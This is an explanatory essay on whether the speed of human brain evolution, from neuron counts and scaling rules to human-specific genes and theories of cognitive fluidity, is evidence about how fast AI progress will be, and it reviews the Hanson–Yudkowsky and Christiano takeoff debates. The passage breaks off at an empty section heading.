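# Human evolution as evidence about the speed of AI progress

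## What is the argument from human evolution?

The argument from human evolution is a way of forecasting the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) progress from how quickly human intelligence evolved. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago, after nervous systems had already been evolving for more than 500 million years. The abilities that separate humans from other apes, including language and engineering, therefore appeared in roughly the last hundredth of the history of nervous systems. Some forecasters infer that AI will also complete the remaining steps quickly once it has most of the right design. Others reply that the pace of the last steps depends on which steps came before and on the resources available, so human evolution is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress.

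The dispute is relevant to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff is continuous if progress follows earlier trends and discontinuous if it jumps far above them. If the last steps to general intelligence are few and easy, a discontinuous takeoff is more plausible, and such a takeoff would leave governments and developers less time to react.

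### The timeline

The earliest dates are rough. *Five Breakthroughs* (2021), a model of brain evolution from early animals to humans, places the first neurons around 600 million years ago. Budd (2015), in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems*, argued that they originated somewhat later, towards the end of the Ediacaran period. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) favours the same timing and dates the end of that period to about 539 million years ago. The ancestor of all living mammals lived about 218 million years ago, according to the estimate used in *Ancient evolutionary origins of epigenetic regulation associated with posttraumatic stress disorder*. Estimates for the common ancestor of living primates vary more widely, from 55 to 87 million years ago in the studies reviewed by *Using Phylogenomic Data to Explore the Effects of Relaxed Clocks*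 (2018). The split between the human and chimpanzee lineages is dated more firmly. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts it between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago.

Members of the human lineage after that split are called hominins. The figures for their brain volumes come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023), which compiles measurements of fossil braincases.

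| Event | Millions of years ago | Mean brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | about 540–600 | |
| Ancestor of living mammals | about 218 | |
| Ancestor of living primates | 55–87 | |
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | 5.5–6.3 | 405 ml (living chimpanzees) |
| *Australopithecus* | from about 4 | 446 ml (*A. afarensis*) |
| *Homo erectus* | from about 2 | 959 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* | from about 0.3 | 1,499 ml (Pleistocene); 1,330 ml (today) |

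Some of these averages rest on very few skulls: four for *A. afarensis* and fifteen for *Homo erectus*. The earliest fossil in the sequence, *Sahelanthropus* from Chad, had a brain of 360 to 370 ml and lived about seven million years ago, before the genetic estimate of the split. Either that estimate is too recent or *Sahelanthropus* was not a hominin. Which is true makes little difference here, because brains hardly grew in the first two million years after the split. Most of the growth, a tripling, happened in the last three million years.

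Specialists disagree about how smooth that growth was. Tattersall and colleagues describe it as episodic and irregular, and find it in at least three separate lineages of *Homo*. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports gradual growth within each species, faster in the later ones, based on an analysis of 285 skulls that allowed for body size and uncertainty about the family tree. Neither account contains a single leap from an ape-sized brain to a human-sized one. If human evolution included a discontinuity, it was in what brains could do rather than in their volume.

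### Architecture, scaling and learned content

"Progress" in a brain or an AI system can mean a change in its architecture, scale or learned content. Architecture is the general design of the parts, their wiring and their learning rules. Scaling makes the system larger or trains it for longer without changing the architecture. Learned content is what the system has picked up from experience or data.

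AI offers clear examples of changes in architecture, scale and learned content. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, was a change of architecture introduced in 2017. The step from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to GPT-3 was mostly scaling, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives those counts. Training a finished model on more documents adds learned content.

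The fossil record mixes these kinds of change together, though occasionally one occurs without another. Australopiths were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, and Tattersall and colleagues find no accompanying growth in their brains. Much later, the average *Homo sapiens* brain shrank by about a tenth while human knowledge grew enormously. A gain in ability is therefore weak evidence about which kind of change produced it, and forecasts depend heavily on the kind. Human brains are a little over three times the size of chimpanzee brains, whereas AI developers increased model size more than a hundredfold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, in little more than a year. If apes lacked scale, AI developers can supply it almost at once, but a missing piece of architecture could take researchers a month or several decades to find.

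### Evolution's search and learning within a life

Natural selection and individual learning both shaped the human mind, but they run at very different speeds. Natural selection searches over designs, and each round of the search takes a generation. Gene variants that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common, and some reach fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries them. Learning happens within a lifetime, as each brain adjusts its own connections from moment to moment. The genome is far too small to list those connections. It supplies an architecture, learning rules and some ready-made behaviour, and the brain learns the rest from experience.

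The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a rough estimate of the difference in Pope (2023), *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts twenty years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes to their children's generation, he calculates, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. He treats an update in a brain and a step of selection as equally informative, which nobody has measured, but the gap is so large that culture would still be faster even if the estimate were off by a large factor.

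AI development also has two levels. Researchers choose an architecture and a learning rule, and then a training run gradually adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. Evolution can be matched with training, since both are automatic searches whose results no person designed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for a different match in Byrnes (2021), *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle many kinds of task, including new ones.) He matched the genome with the program's source code, learning within a life with the training run, an adult's way of thinking with the trained model, and evolution with the engineers. His main reason is that automatic search suits programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to design, such as image classifiers, whereas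 learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run and rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them directly.

Large language models make the analogy with evolution less clear. During training, they learn to pick up new patterns from the text in front of them, though nobody programs them to, and this ability looks like a learning rule that training has found. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, called pre-training, the initial training on internet text, "crappy evolution". He meant that it is a practical way to reach a starting point with a good deal built in. Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge, whereas pre-training supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pre-training does both.

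Byrnes's comparison is still the better guide to the pace of AI progress. The last algorithmic steps are the design changes that still separate a capable AI system from human-level general intelligence, and researchers make most such changes. On this reading, six million years of hominin evolution are evidence about how long researchers will take to find those steps, but poor evidence about how suddenly a model will improve during a training run.

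### The argument and the reply

The argument for quick last steps has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the design of the human brain existed before there were humans.
2. The remaining gap, between an ape's abilities and human general intelligence, closed quickly by evolutionary standards.
3. AI development resembles evolution in whatever respect made that gap close quickly.
4. So once AI has most of the right design, the last steps will be quick, and will consist largely of scaling and of connecting parts that already exist.

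The reply has the same form:

1. How soon a step can follow depends on which steps came before it (path dependence) and on limits of supply (resource constraints).
2. Hominins took the last steps quickly because the earlier steps were in place and because their energy, lifespans and populations allowed it.
3. AI has taken its steps in its own order, under constraints of its own: compute, data, money and researchers.
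4. So the last steps in AI can be fast or slow, and the human case does not determine which.

Both sides can accept that the gap closed quickly. They disagree about how closely AI development resembles evolution. Most comparisons of the two have the same form: evolution has some property, AI development is sufficiently like evolution, so AI development has the property too. The second step is a common weak point, because the conclusion depends on it and it tends to get the least defence. Defending it requires an account of what made the change fast in hominins and evidence that the same cause operates in AI, and a likeness between brains and neural networks alone provides neither.

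The other premises are less secure than they look. Whether most of the design predates humans depends on the level of detail, since two brains with the same large parts can differ in their fine wiring and neuron counts. Whether the human changes came quickly depends on whether time is counted in years or generations. Six million years at twenty years per generation is about 300,000 rounds of selection, which leaves room for many changes of design. But small early animals bred much faster than apes do, so the human period makes up even less than one hundredth of the total when counted in generations. There is also no agreed way to apply the proportion to AI. A hundredth of seventy years of AI research is about eight months, but a recent eight months contains far more computing and researchers than eight months in the 1960s. At best, the argument is a reason to expect the final stretch of AI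 progress to finish sooner than a steady pace would suggest.

The reply also has a weakness, because "fast or slow" is compatible with any outcome. It can't be used to forecast anything until someone identifies the earlier steps and the resources that mattered for hominins and shows where AI stands on each.

### The debate since 2008

The modern dispute began in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and some later ones. Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic, ignorant of human history, who wrongly concludes that chimpanzees must be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas because they share 95 per cent of the hominin genome. He wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold"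 in general intelligence. In support he noted that the two brains have similar gross anatomy, but he also acknowledged that millions of years allow a good deal of complex adaptation, that the gain might be the sum of a cascade of changes, and that none of this need apply to machines that people build. He also used hominin brain growth to argue about the returns on extra computing power. In 2011, Hanson argued that humans came to dominate by accumulating knowledge through culture, which needed no large advantage in architecture. In 2013 he added that overall growth had risen suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, so one new factor was unlikely to cause another such rise. Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance to a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky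 gave it more than 10 per cent.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reopened the question in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also argued that human evolution provides little evidence about AI, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select AI for it. In a published dialogue (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky answered that, whatever selection favoured, adding a modest number of genes to something like a chimpanzee opened many new domains at once, so the space of possible designs must contain steps of that kind. This is a fair inference about brains, but it leaves open whether AI research will reach such a step by the same route. Yudkowsky himself observed that GPT-3 was shallower than a chimpanzee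 yet covered a wide range of problems.

Later contributions have focused on what caused the human acceleration. Pope traced it to a flaw in evolution: almost everything an animal learned was lost at its death, until culture began to carry some of it over. He argued that AI training has no comparable waste to recover, so the human case is no evidence of a sudden jump in AI. He still thought a fast takeoff possible by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares do treat the human case as evidence of a sudden jump. In their supplement they describe the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of a chimpanzee's, and compare the result to a pile of uranium, where a little more of the same material turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. They concede that nobody knows which change in hominins mattered, so nobody can say how far AI is from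 an equivalent point. They write that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that it might take a new architecture and a decade of research. They also grant that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

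## Was the human brain's design already in place in other primates?

Judged by its large parts and cell numbers, most of the human brain's design was in place long before humans existed. The strongest evidence comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose group found a practical way to count the neurons in whole brains. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its size. But we can learn little about wiring or learning rules from cell counts, and some human genes and cell properties appear to be new.

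### How to count the neurons in a brain

For decades textbooks put the number of neurons at 100 billion. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes asking senior neuroscientists in 2007 where such figures came from. None could cite an original source. Neurons are hard to count because their density varies from place to place, so a count from one thin slice may not hold for the rest of the brain. Her group's method, the isotropic fractionator, gets rid of the unevenness by dissolving the tissue. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe the steps:

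1. The researchers cut a preserved brain into regions and weigh each piece.
2. They grind each piece in detergent. This destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei floating in the liquid, one for each cell.
3. They stain the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA, shake the liquid until it is uniform, and count the nuclei in four small samples under a microscope. Multiplying by the total volume gives the number of cells.
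4. They add an antibody that marks NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and check at least 500 nuclei for it. The share with the marker gives the number of neurons.

The group's first human sample was four men's brains, which weighed an average of 1.5 kg and had an average of 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. Based on measurements of other primates, Herculano-Houzel had expected a primate brain of that weight to have 93 billion neurons, so the total was within 8 per cent of the prediction. The predictions were less accurate for individual parts of the brain. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in perception, language and planning, has 16 billion neurons, fewer than the 25 billion predicted for a primate brain of that weight. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement and contributes to thought, has 69 billion,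 more than the 61 billion predicted.

The figure of 86 billion is uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that a sample of four supports only a range of 73 to 99 billion for the average. A second group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion. Their brains were lighter than the men's, but nobody has fully explained the lower count. Goriely also points out that not every type of neuron produces NeuN. This uncertainty matters little for the comparison with other animals, because even 67 billion is much closer to the primate rule's prediction for the women's average brain weight (about 80 billion) than to the rodent rule's (about 11 billion).

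### Scaling rules for rodents and primates

A scaling rule relates the mass of a brain to the number of neurons in it. Mass is proportional to the number of neurons raised to an exponent, which Herculano-Houzel gives as 1.55 for rodents and 1.06 for primates (often rounded to 1.6 and 1.1). With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain would be about 35 times heavier, and a primate brain only about 11 times heavier. Rodent neurons, including their branches, get larger on average as their number increases, whereas primate neurons stay roughly the same size.

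Two South American animals make the difference concrete. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75 g brain with 1.6 billion neurons. The capuchin monkey has a smaller brain, at 52 g, but 3.7 billion neurons. Scaling each brain up to 86 billion neurons gives very different weights:

- Capybara: 75 g × (86 ÷ 1.6)¹·⁵⁵ ≈ 75 g × 480 ≈ 36 kg
- Capuchin: 52 g × (86 ÷ 3.7)¹·⁰⁶ ≈ 52 g × 28 ≈ 1.5 kg

The capuchin calculation gives the weight of a human brain. Herculano-Houzel's own estimate for the rodent, based on all the species in her sample, is 35 kg. The heaviest brain she cites, a blue whale's, weighs 9 kg.

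The rodent estimate extrapolates to a brain hundreds of times larger than the largest in the sample, and data from a broader set of animals give a less extreme result. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report an exponent of 1.29 across many non-primate mammals and 1.13 across primates. On those figures, a non-primate brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh roughly 6 to 8 kg, as some living whales' brains do. The primate advantage is much larger in the cortex. On the same data, a non-primate cortex with 16 billion neurons would weigh around 20 kg, compared with 1.2 kg in humans.

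The magazine Sapiens dates this change in brain organisation to more than 60 million years ago, soon after primates branched off from their rodent-like relatives. Hominins therefore inherited a brain that could gain neurons with relatively little added size and weight. In a dialogue with Yudkowsky about AI forecasting, Carl Shulman described the change as an innovation in "hardware" rather than "software", and noted that dense packing also shortens the time signals take to cross the brain. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a more compact chip, not a better learning algorithm. The rule is approximate. DeCasien, Barton and Higham write in *Understanding the human brain* that neuron density does fall as primate brains get larger, though perhaps less than in other mammals.

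In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (Striedter, Avise and Ayala, 2013), Herculano-Houzel applied the primate rule to apes and fossil hominins. The rule predicts about 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee, a third of the human number. It predicts 27 to 35 billion for *Australopithecus* and its relative *Paranthropus*, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. She calculated the fossil figures from braincase volumes by assuming the rule, so they can't be used to test whether extinct hominins followed it.

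### Elephants, whales and the limits of counting

One brain can have more neurons than another in total but fewer in the parts that matter for general intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, dissected the brain of one adult male African elephant. The brain had 257 billion neurons, about three times the human number, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex had more than twice the mass of a human cortex but about a third as many neurons.

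| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk or from the very low-pitched calls elephants use to communicate.

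The elephant neuron counts also revealed a weakness in the group's own theory. They had proposed that cognitive ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, which implies that elephants should have far greater cognitive ability than people. They now emphasize cortical neurons alone. This revision is sensible, but they made it after seeing the elephant result, so it needs support from other species.

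Whales could provide evidence, but researchers disagree on how many cortical neurons they have. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 3.2 billion in a minke whale, close to the 3.4 billion that the non-primate rule predicts. An earlier team had estimated 12.8 billion for the same species by stereology, a method that counts cells in a sample of thin slices and extrapolates. The same method gave more than 37 billion for the pilot whale, over twice the human figure. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high estimates to too few samples. Their count covers only half the brain of one animal, although they processed its cortex in 148 blocks. If the older pilot whale figure is right, humans do not have the most cortical neurons, and the number of these neurons alone can't explain what sets humans apart.

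The review *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the evidence linking neuron numbers to ability ambiguous even among primates. Comparisons within species are also mixed. Guppies from lines bred for larger brains do better on cognitive tests, but laboratory mice with more neurons do not, and in humans the effect seems moderate and differs between the sexes. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying a rule found across species to individuals within a species, since the causes of variation may differ. She also suggests that ability might rise faster than the number of neurons, or jump once the number passes a threshold. That would fit a sudden human advance from scaling alone, but she has no measurement of such a threshold.

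### Is the human frontal cortex unusually large?

Many researchers expected any new design in the human brain to appear in the frontal cortex, especially in its forward part, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and working memory. The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated about a century ago that the prefrontal cortex takes up 29 per cent of the cortical surface in humans, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and 11.5 per cent in rhesus monkeys. *The prefrontal cortex*, a recent review, still cites those figures.

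*Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that the frontal cortex grows faster than the rest of the cortex whenever mammalian brains get bigger, so a larger share in humans is not enough to show a change of design. The dispute is over whether the human frontal cortex is larger than that trend predicts. In 2002 Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues compared brain scans of 10 humans, 15 great apes, four lesser apes and five monkeys. They concluded that the human frontal cortex fits the trend, taking up about the same share of the brain as in great apes, according to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*. They did not conclude that it was unimportant. Some areas within it could have grown at the expense of others, or its connections could have become richer, without changing its overall share.

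Later measurements conflict. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, scanned 46 brains from 11 primate species and found that the largest relative difference between human and other primate prefrontal regions was in white matter, which is mainly long-distance nerve fibres. Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, rejected claims of this kind. They found that frontal areas had grown quickly in humans, but along with other parts of the brain. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) supports their conclusion with neuron counts, which put about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in the prefrontal region in both humans and other primates.

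Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers draw the boundary of the prefrontal cortex. Several studies, including the 2016 neuron count, counted as prefrontal everything in front of a bend in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues tested that shortcut in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (2018), using scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. The shortcut put the prefrontal share of cortical grey matter, where the cell bodies lie, at 15 per cent in humans and 14 per cent in chimpanzees. A boundary based on the cell layers raised those shares to 21 and 17 per cent, which showed that the shortcut had missed more of the human prefrontal cortex than of the chimpanzee's. The gap was wider in white matter, where the human share was 1.7 times the chimpanzee's.

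Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that three species are too few to establish the trend across primates, so their result doesn't settle whether the human prefrontal share is larger than expected for a primate brain of that size. The choice of comparison also matters, because the human prefrontal cortex looks exceptionally large next to the primary visual cortex, which is itself relatively small in humans. DeCasien and colleagues consider the question unresolved.

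For the argument about AI, knowing how large the effect could be is more useful than settling who is right. In the scans by Donahue and colleagues, humans had 4.5 times as much prefrontal grey matter as chimpanzees. Most of that difference comes from the whole cortex being 3.8 times as large, and the larger prefrontal share adds a factor of only 1.2. Even if the critics of Semendeferi are right about grey matter, the human prefrontal cortex is larger mostly because the whole brain is larger.

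### Human genes that enlarge the cortex

Some genes that affect brain growth exist only in humans and their extinct relatives. Two of the best studied, ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, arose from partial copies of older genes. Both act on progenitor cells, the dividing cells in the embryo that produce neurons. If there are more progenitors, or they keep dividing for longer, the cortex ends up with more neurons.

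Florio, Albert and colleagues (2015) switched on ARHGAP11B in mouse embryos. The pool of progenitors grew, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold. In 2020 Heide, Haffner and colleagues repeated the test in marmosets, which are primates, and again found a larger and more folded cortex in the fetus. These experiments show that a single gene can make the cortex larger and more folded, as it is in humans, but not how much of the human increase the gene caused. Fiddes, Lodewijk and colleagues (2018) found that another gene, NOTCH2NL, delays when progenitors turn into neurons. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only non-working versions of it. People who are missing the stretch of chromosome that contains NOTCH2NL often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, although other genes in the same stretch may contribute.

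One rival explanation for such effects involves DUF1220, a short protein segment that human genes encode in unusually many copies. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies drove the increase in neuron numbers as brains grew larger in monkeys, apes and humans.

ARHGAP11B, NOTCH2NL and, if the hypothesis is right, DUF1220 therefore mainly alter brain size. The fact that ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL are new genes does not imply that the human brain uses new algorithms. Evolution would need genetic changes like these even to scale up an existing design, because selection cannot increase brain size without changing genes.

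### Slower development

Human brains also take longer to mature. Miller, Duka and colleagues (2012) found that myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals along nerve fibres, reached adult levels in the chimpanzee cortex at about sexual maturity but kept growing in the human cortex beyond late adolescence. Another partly copied human gene, SRGAP2C, slows the development of connections between neurons. When Charrier, Joshi and colleagues (2012) introduced it into mouse neurons, the small spines that receive signals took longer to mature and ended up more densely packed.

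These are changes in timing, though SRGAP2C also affects the number of connections. A longer period of flexibility gives a child more experience to learn from before the brain's circuits settle. The closest AI equivalent is a longer training run, which counts as scaling if the learning rule stays the same. Humans seem to have continued a trend toward longer childhoods that began earlier. DeCasien and colleagues describe an extended juvenile period as characteristic of apes in general and link it to the large ape cerebellum, which keeps growing after birth.

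### Cell types and ion channels

The best evidence for a change in the computation itself would be a new kind of neuron, or a known kind that processes signals in a new way. But new kinds are rare. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* notes that primates share almost all the brain structures and cell types found in mice. Closer relatives are even more alike. Jorstad, Song and colleagues (2023) compared gene activity in individual cells from one region of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two monkey species. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had very similar mixtures of cell types, and only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity unique to humans.

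A few hundred genes could still matter a lot. DeCasien and colleagues list human differences in gene activity in the cerebellum, hippocampus and other regions. They also list an unusual chemical profile in the striatum, a deep structure involved in motivation and habit, and this profile might favour cooperation. They call these differences potential because the comparisons cover so few species. Researchers would also have to link each difference to something a circuit does before treating it as a change of algorithm.

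Ion channels are a more direct candidate. These pores in a neuron's membrane control its electrical activity, and their number affects how the neuron combines incoming signals. Beaulieu-Laroche, Brown and colleagues (2021) recorded from one type of large cortical neuron in ten mammal species. In nine of them, channel density increased predictably with neuron size, but human neurons had far fewer channels than expected for their size. This could change how the neurons compute, but it could also save energy that the brain spends elsewhere. The sample included macaques and marmosets but no apes other than humans, so the change may have happened before the human lineage split from the chimpanzee's.

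Work on the shape of neurons has the same gap. *Of mice and men*, for example, argues that the branching of dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, sets human networks apart from those of mice. But the last common ancestor of humans and mice lived long before the first apes, so a difference between the two species doesn't show that anything changed in the last six million years, the period the argument about AI depends on.

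### Growth at different rates

Brains can also change by mosaic evolution, in which some parts grow more than others. In scans by Donahue and colleagues, the human cortex as a whole has 3.8 times as much grey matter as a chimpanzee's, but the primary visual cortex has only 1.9 times as much and the primary motor cortex only 1.4 times. Association areas, which combine information from several sources, grew more than these primary areas. *A Brain for Speech* describes the prefrontal cortex as expanding together with association areas in the parietal and temporal lobes, while sensory and motor areas changed less. At a smaller scale, *Spatial organization of neurons* (Semendeferi et al., 2011) describes one frontal area as enlarged in humans and another as smaller than expected.

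Mosaic change mainly alters the relative size of existing parts, but it can still affect what the brain does by giving some tasks more capacity than others. It can also happen quickly. DeCasien and colleagues cite experiments in which selective breeding changed the relative size of one region of the guppy brain within a few generations, without changing the others. Hominins had hundreds of thousands of generations, enough for the relative sizes of brain regions to change a great deal.

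But this rebalancing was under way before hominins appeared. In great apes and hominins, the cerebellum grew three to four times as fast relative to the cortex as it did in other monkeys and apes. The rebalancing also continued late in the human lineage. Modern human and Neanderthal brains were about the same size, but modern human brains are rounder, with larger parietal and cerebellar regions. The brain's proportions can change in this way while its volume stays nearly constant, so brain size is an incomplete record of its evolution.

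### From anatomy to algorithm

There is strong comparative evidence that the parts of the human brain were already in place in other primates. Humans and other apes have the same major brain structures, nearly the same cell types and similar ratios of cortical to cerebellar neurons. The anatomy gives little support to the idea that the human brain required an entirely new large structure.

The evidence is much weaker for wiring and learning rules, partly because the isotropic fractionator, the method used to count neurons, reduces a brain to a suspension of nuclei. This destroys the connections, so the counts can't show whether two brains are wired differently or change their connections by different rules. Brain scans preserve more of the structure, and the extra prefrontal white matter suggests there may be a difference in long-range wiring, but scans don't show how a circuit learns.

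Brains with similar anatomy could therefore run different algorithms. The changes in ion channels and in the development of connections show how this might happen. A few genes could alter how neurons combine signals or how long they stay adaptable, while the brain keeps the same parts in much the same proportions. Nobody has shown or ruled out that such a change produced human general intelligence. If one did, fossil skulls and neuron counts would still look much as they do now.

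## Did connecting existing abilities make the difference?

Better connections between existing abilities probably contributed to human intelligence, but nobody has shown that they were a separate cause. Under this proposal, apes already had most of the relevant abilities, such as keeping track of social relationships and using tools, and humans became able to combine them. This fits the anatomy, since new wiring would leave the brain's large parts and cell types mostly unchanged. But a growing brain might gain such connections automatically, a few genes might specify them, or people might learn to combine abilities through language. Forecasts about AI depend on which of these happened.

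### Cognitive fluidity

The archaeologist Steven Mithen proposed that the modern mind arose when separate kinds of intelligence merged. In *The Early Prehistory of Human Social Behaviour* (1996), he distinguished social intelligence, technical intelligence (making tools) and natural-history intelligence (understanding animals, plants and landscapes). He called their free combination cognitive fluidity.

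Mithen's evidence was a gap in the archaeological record. Neanderthals made difficult stone tools and hunted large animals, so he credited them with technical and natural-history intelligence close to ours. But he saw no sign that they combined the two by designing weapons for particular prey, or that they combined toolmaking with social life by making beads or pendants. Modern humans were making both kinds of object by about 40,000 years ago.

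Mithen's theory only partly supports the claim that apes already had the separate abilities. He thought chimpanzees had a specialised social intelligence but handled tools and food with general trial-and-error learning. In his account, technical and natural-history intelligence evolved about 1.5 million years ago, long after the split from chimpanzees, and the separate intelligences merged last. He compared natural selection to a programmer who builds and tests each routine separately before joining them.

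Later finds have made Mithen's timing harder to defend. Archaeologists have dated shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco to about 142,000 years ago, and eagle talons that Neanderthals cut and probably wore at Krapina in Croatia to about 130,000 years ago. Mithen had allowed that the potential for cognitive fluidity might be at least 100,000 years old, but Neanderthal ornaments are a more serious problem. *How Neanderthal language differed from modern human*, his recent article in The Conversation, shifts the argument to language, proposing that brain networks in *Homo sapiens* connected clusters of words that stayed isolated in Neanderthals.

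The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned the idea of merging abilities in *The Prehistory of the Mind*, a review for the London Review of Books. He argued that someone who knows about fire and about cows still has to work out what happens when you put the two together, and that nobody had a theory of how minds do this. If Fodor is right, the brain needs both a channel between two abilities and a process that can use what comes through it, and that process might be a new algorithm.

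### Spelke's language hypothesis

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that language connects our existing abilities. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2003), she argued that human infants and other animals share several core knowledge systems, each specialised for one subject, such as objects, other agents, number or the shape of the surroundings. Words can refer to the contents of any of these systems, and grammar can join those words in a phrase such as "left of the blue wall".

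Much of her evidence came from experiments in which people lost their bearings in a room:

1. Hermer and Spelke (1994) hid a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room while a toddler watched, then turned the child around with eyes covered. In an all-white room, the correct corner has the same shape as the one diagonally opposite, so the children searched both about equally.
2. The researchers then made one wall blue, which distinguished the two corners. Adults used the colour, but toddlers still searched both corners. Rats had made similar errors in earlier experiments by Ken Cheng.
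3. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) had adults repeat recorded speech during the task, to keep their language abilities busy. These adults searched like the toddlers. Adults who clapped along to a rhythm instead could still use the blue wall.

Later experiments undermined the conclusion that language is necessary. Learmonth, Nadel and Newcombe (2002) found that young children who ignored the coloured wall in the small room used it in a room with four times the floor area. Sovrano, Bisazza and Vallortigara (2002) found that fish could combine the shape of a tank with the colour of a wall. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) repeated the speech experiment and found that adults could use the colour if they were given explicit instructions or a larger room. A non-verbal spatial task interfered at least as much as speech did.

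The fish show that an animal can combine these two abilities without words, but the experiments tested only this pair, and language may still make some combinations easier. Fodor also objected on logical grounds that a child with only specialised concepts could presumably learn only words for specialised concepts. Spelke can reply that grammar builds new combinations out of old words, but the child must still be able to understand the resulting phrase.

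### Association cortex as a by-product of size

Human association cortex grew much more than the main sensory and motor areas. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* reports that some association areas are up to four times larger in humans than in chimpanzees, based on scans of 30 humans and 29 chimpanzees.

*The evolution of distributed association networks in the human brain* (Buckner and Krienen, 2013) suggested how this growth could have changed the brain's wiring. During development, chemical signals and early activity from the senses organise nearby cortex into hierarchies, in which each area passes its results to the next. As the cortex expanded, more of it lay far from those influences. Buckner and Krienen proposed that these distant areas were free of the usual constraints and connected with one another, forming networks that span the brain.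 "As things get bigger, these in-between regions start wiring to each other," Buckner told Harvard Magazine in *Harvard's Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen say areas of the brain were untethered*.

On this hypothesis, better connections result from scaling, so evolution did not have to select for them separately. The evidence is indirect. *The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* compares two networks involved in controlling behaviour flexibly. As the hypothesis predicts, the network farther from the sensory areas expanded more between macaques and humans, and its activity patterns differ more between the two species. But the difference in expansion was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039).

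Brain size can't be the whole explanation. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* points out that a capybara's brain is nearly as large as a macaque's, yet its cortex consists almost entirely of sensory and motor areas. If growth produced the human association networks, it did so only because primates already had a suitable layout. This path dependence means that scaling a different design might not have had the same effect.

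### Connections in humans and chimpanzees

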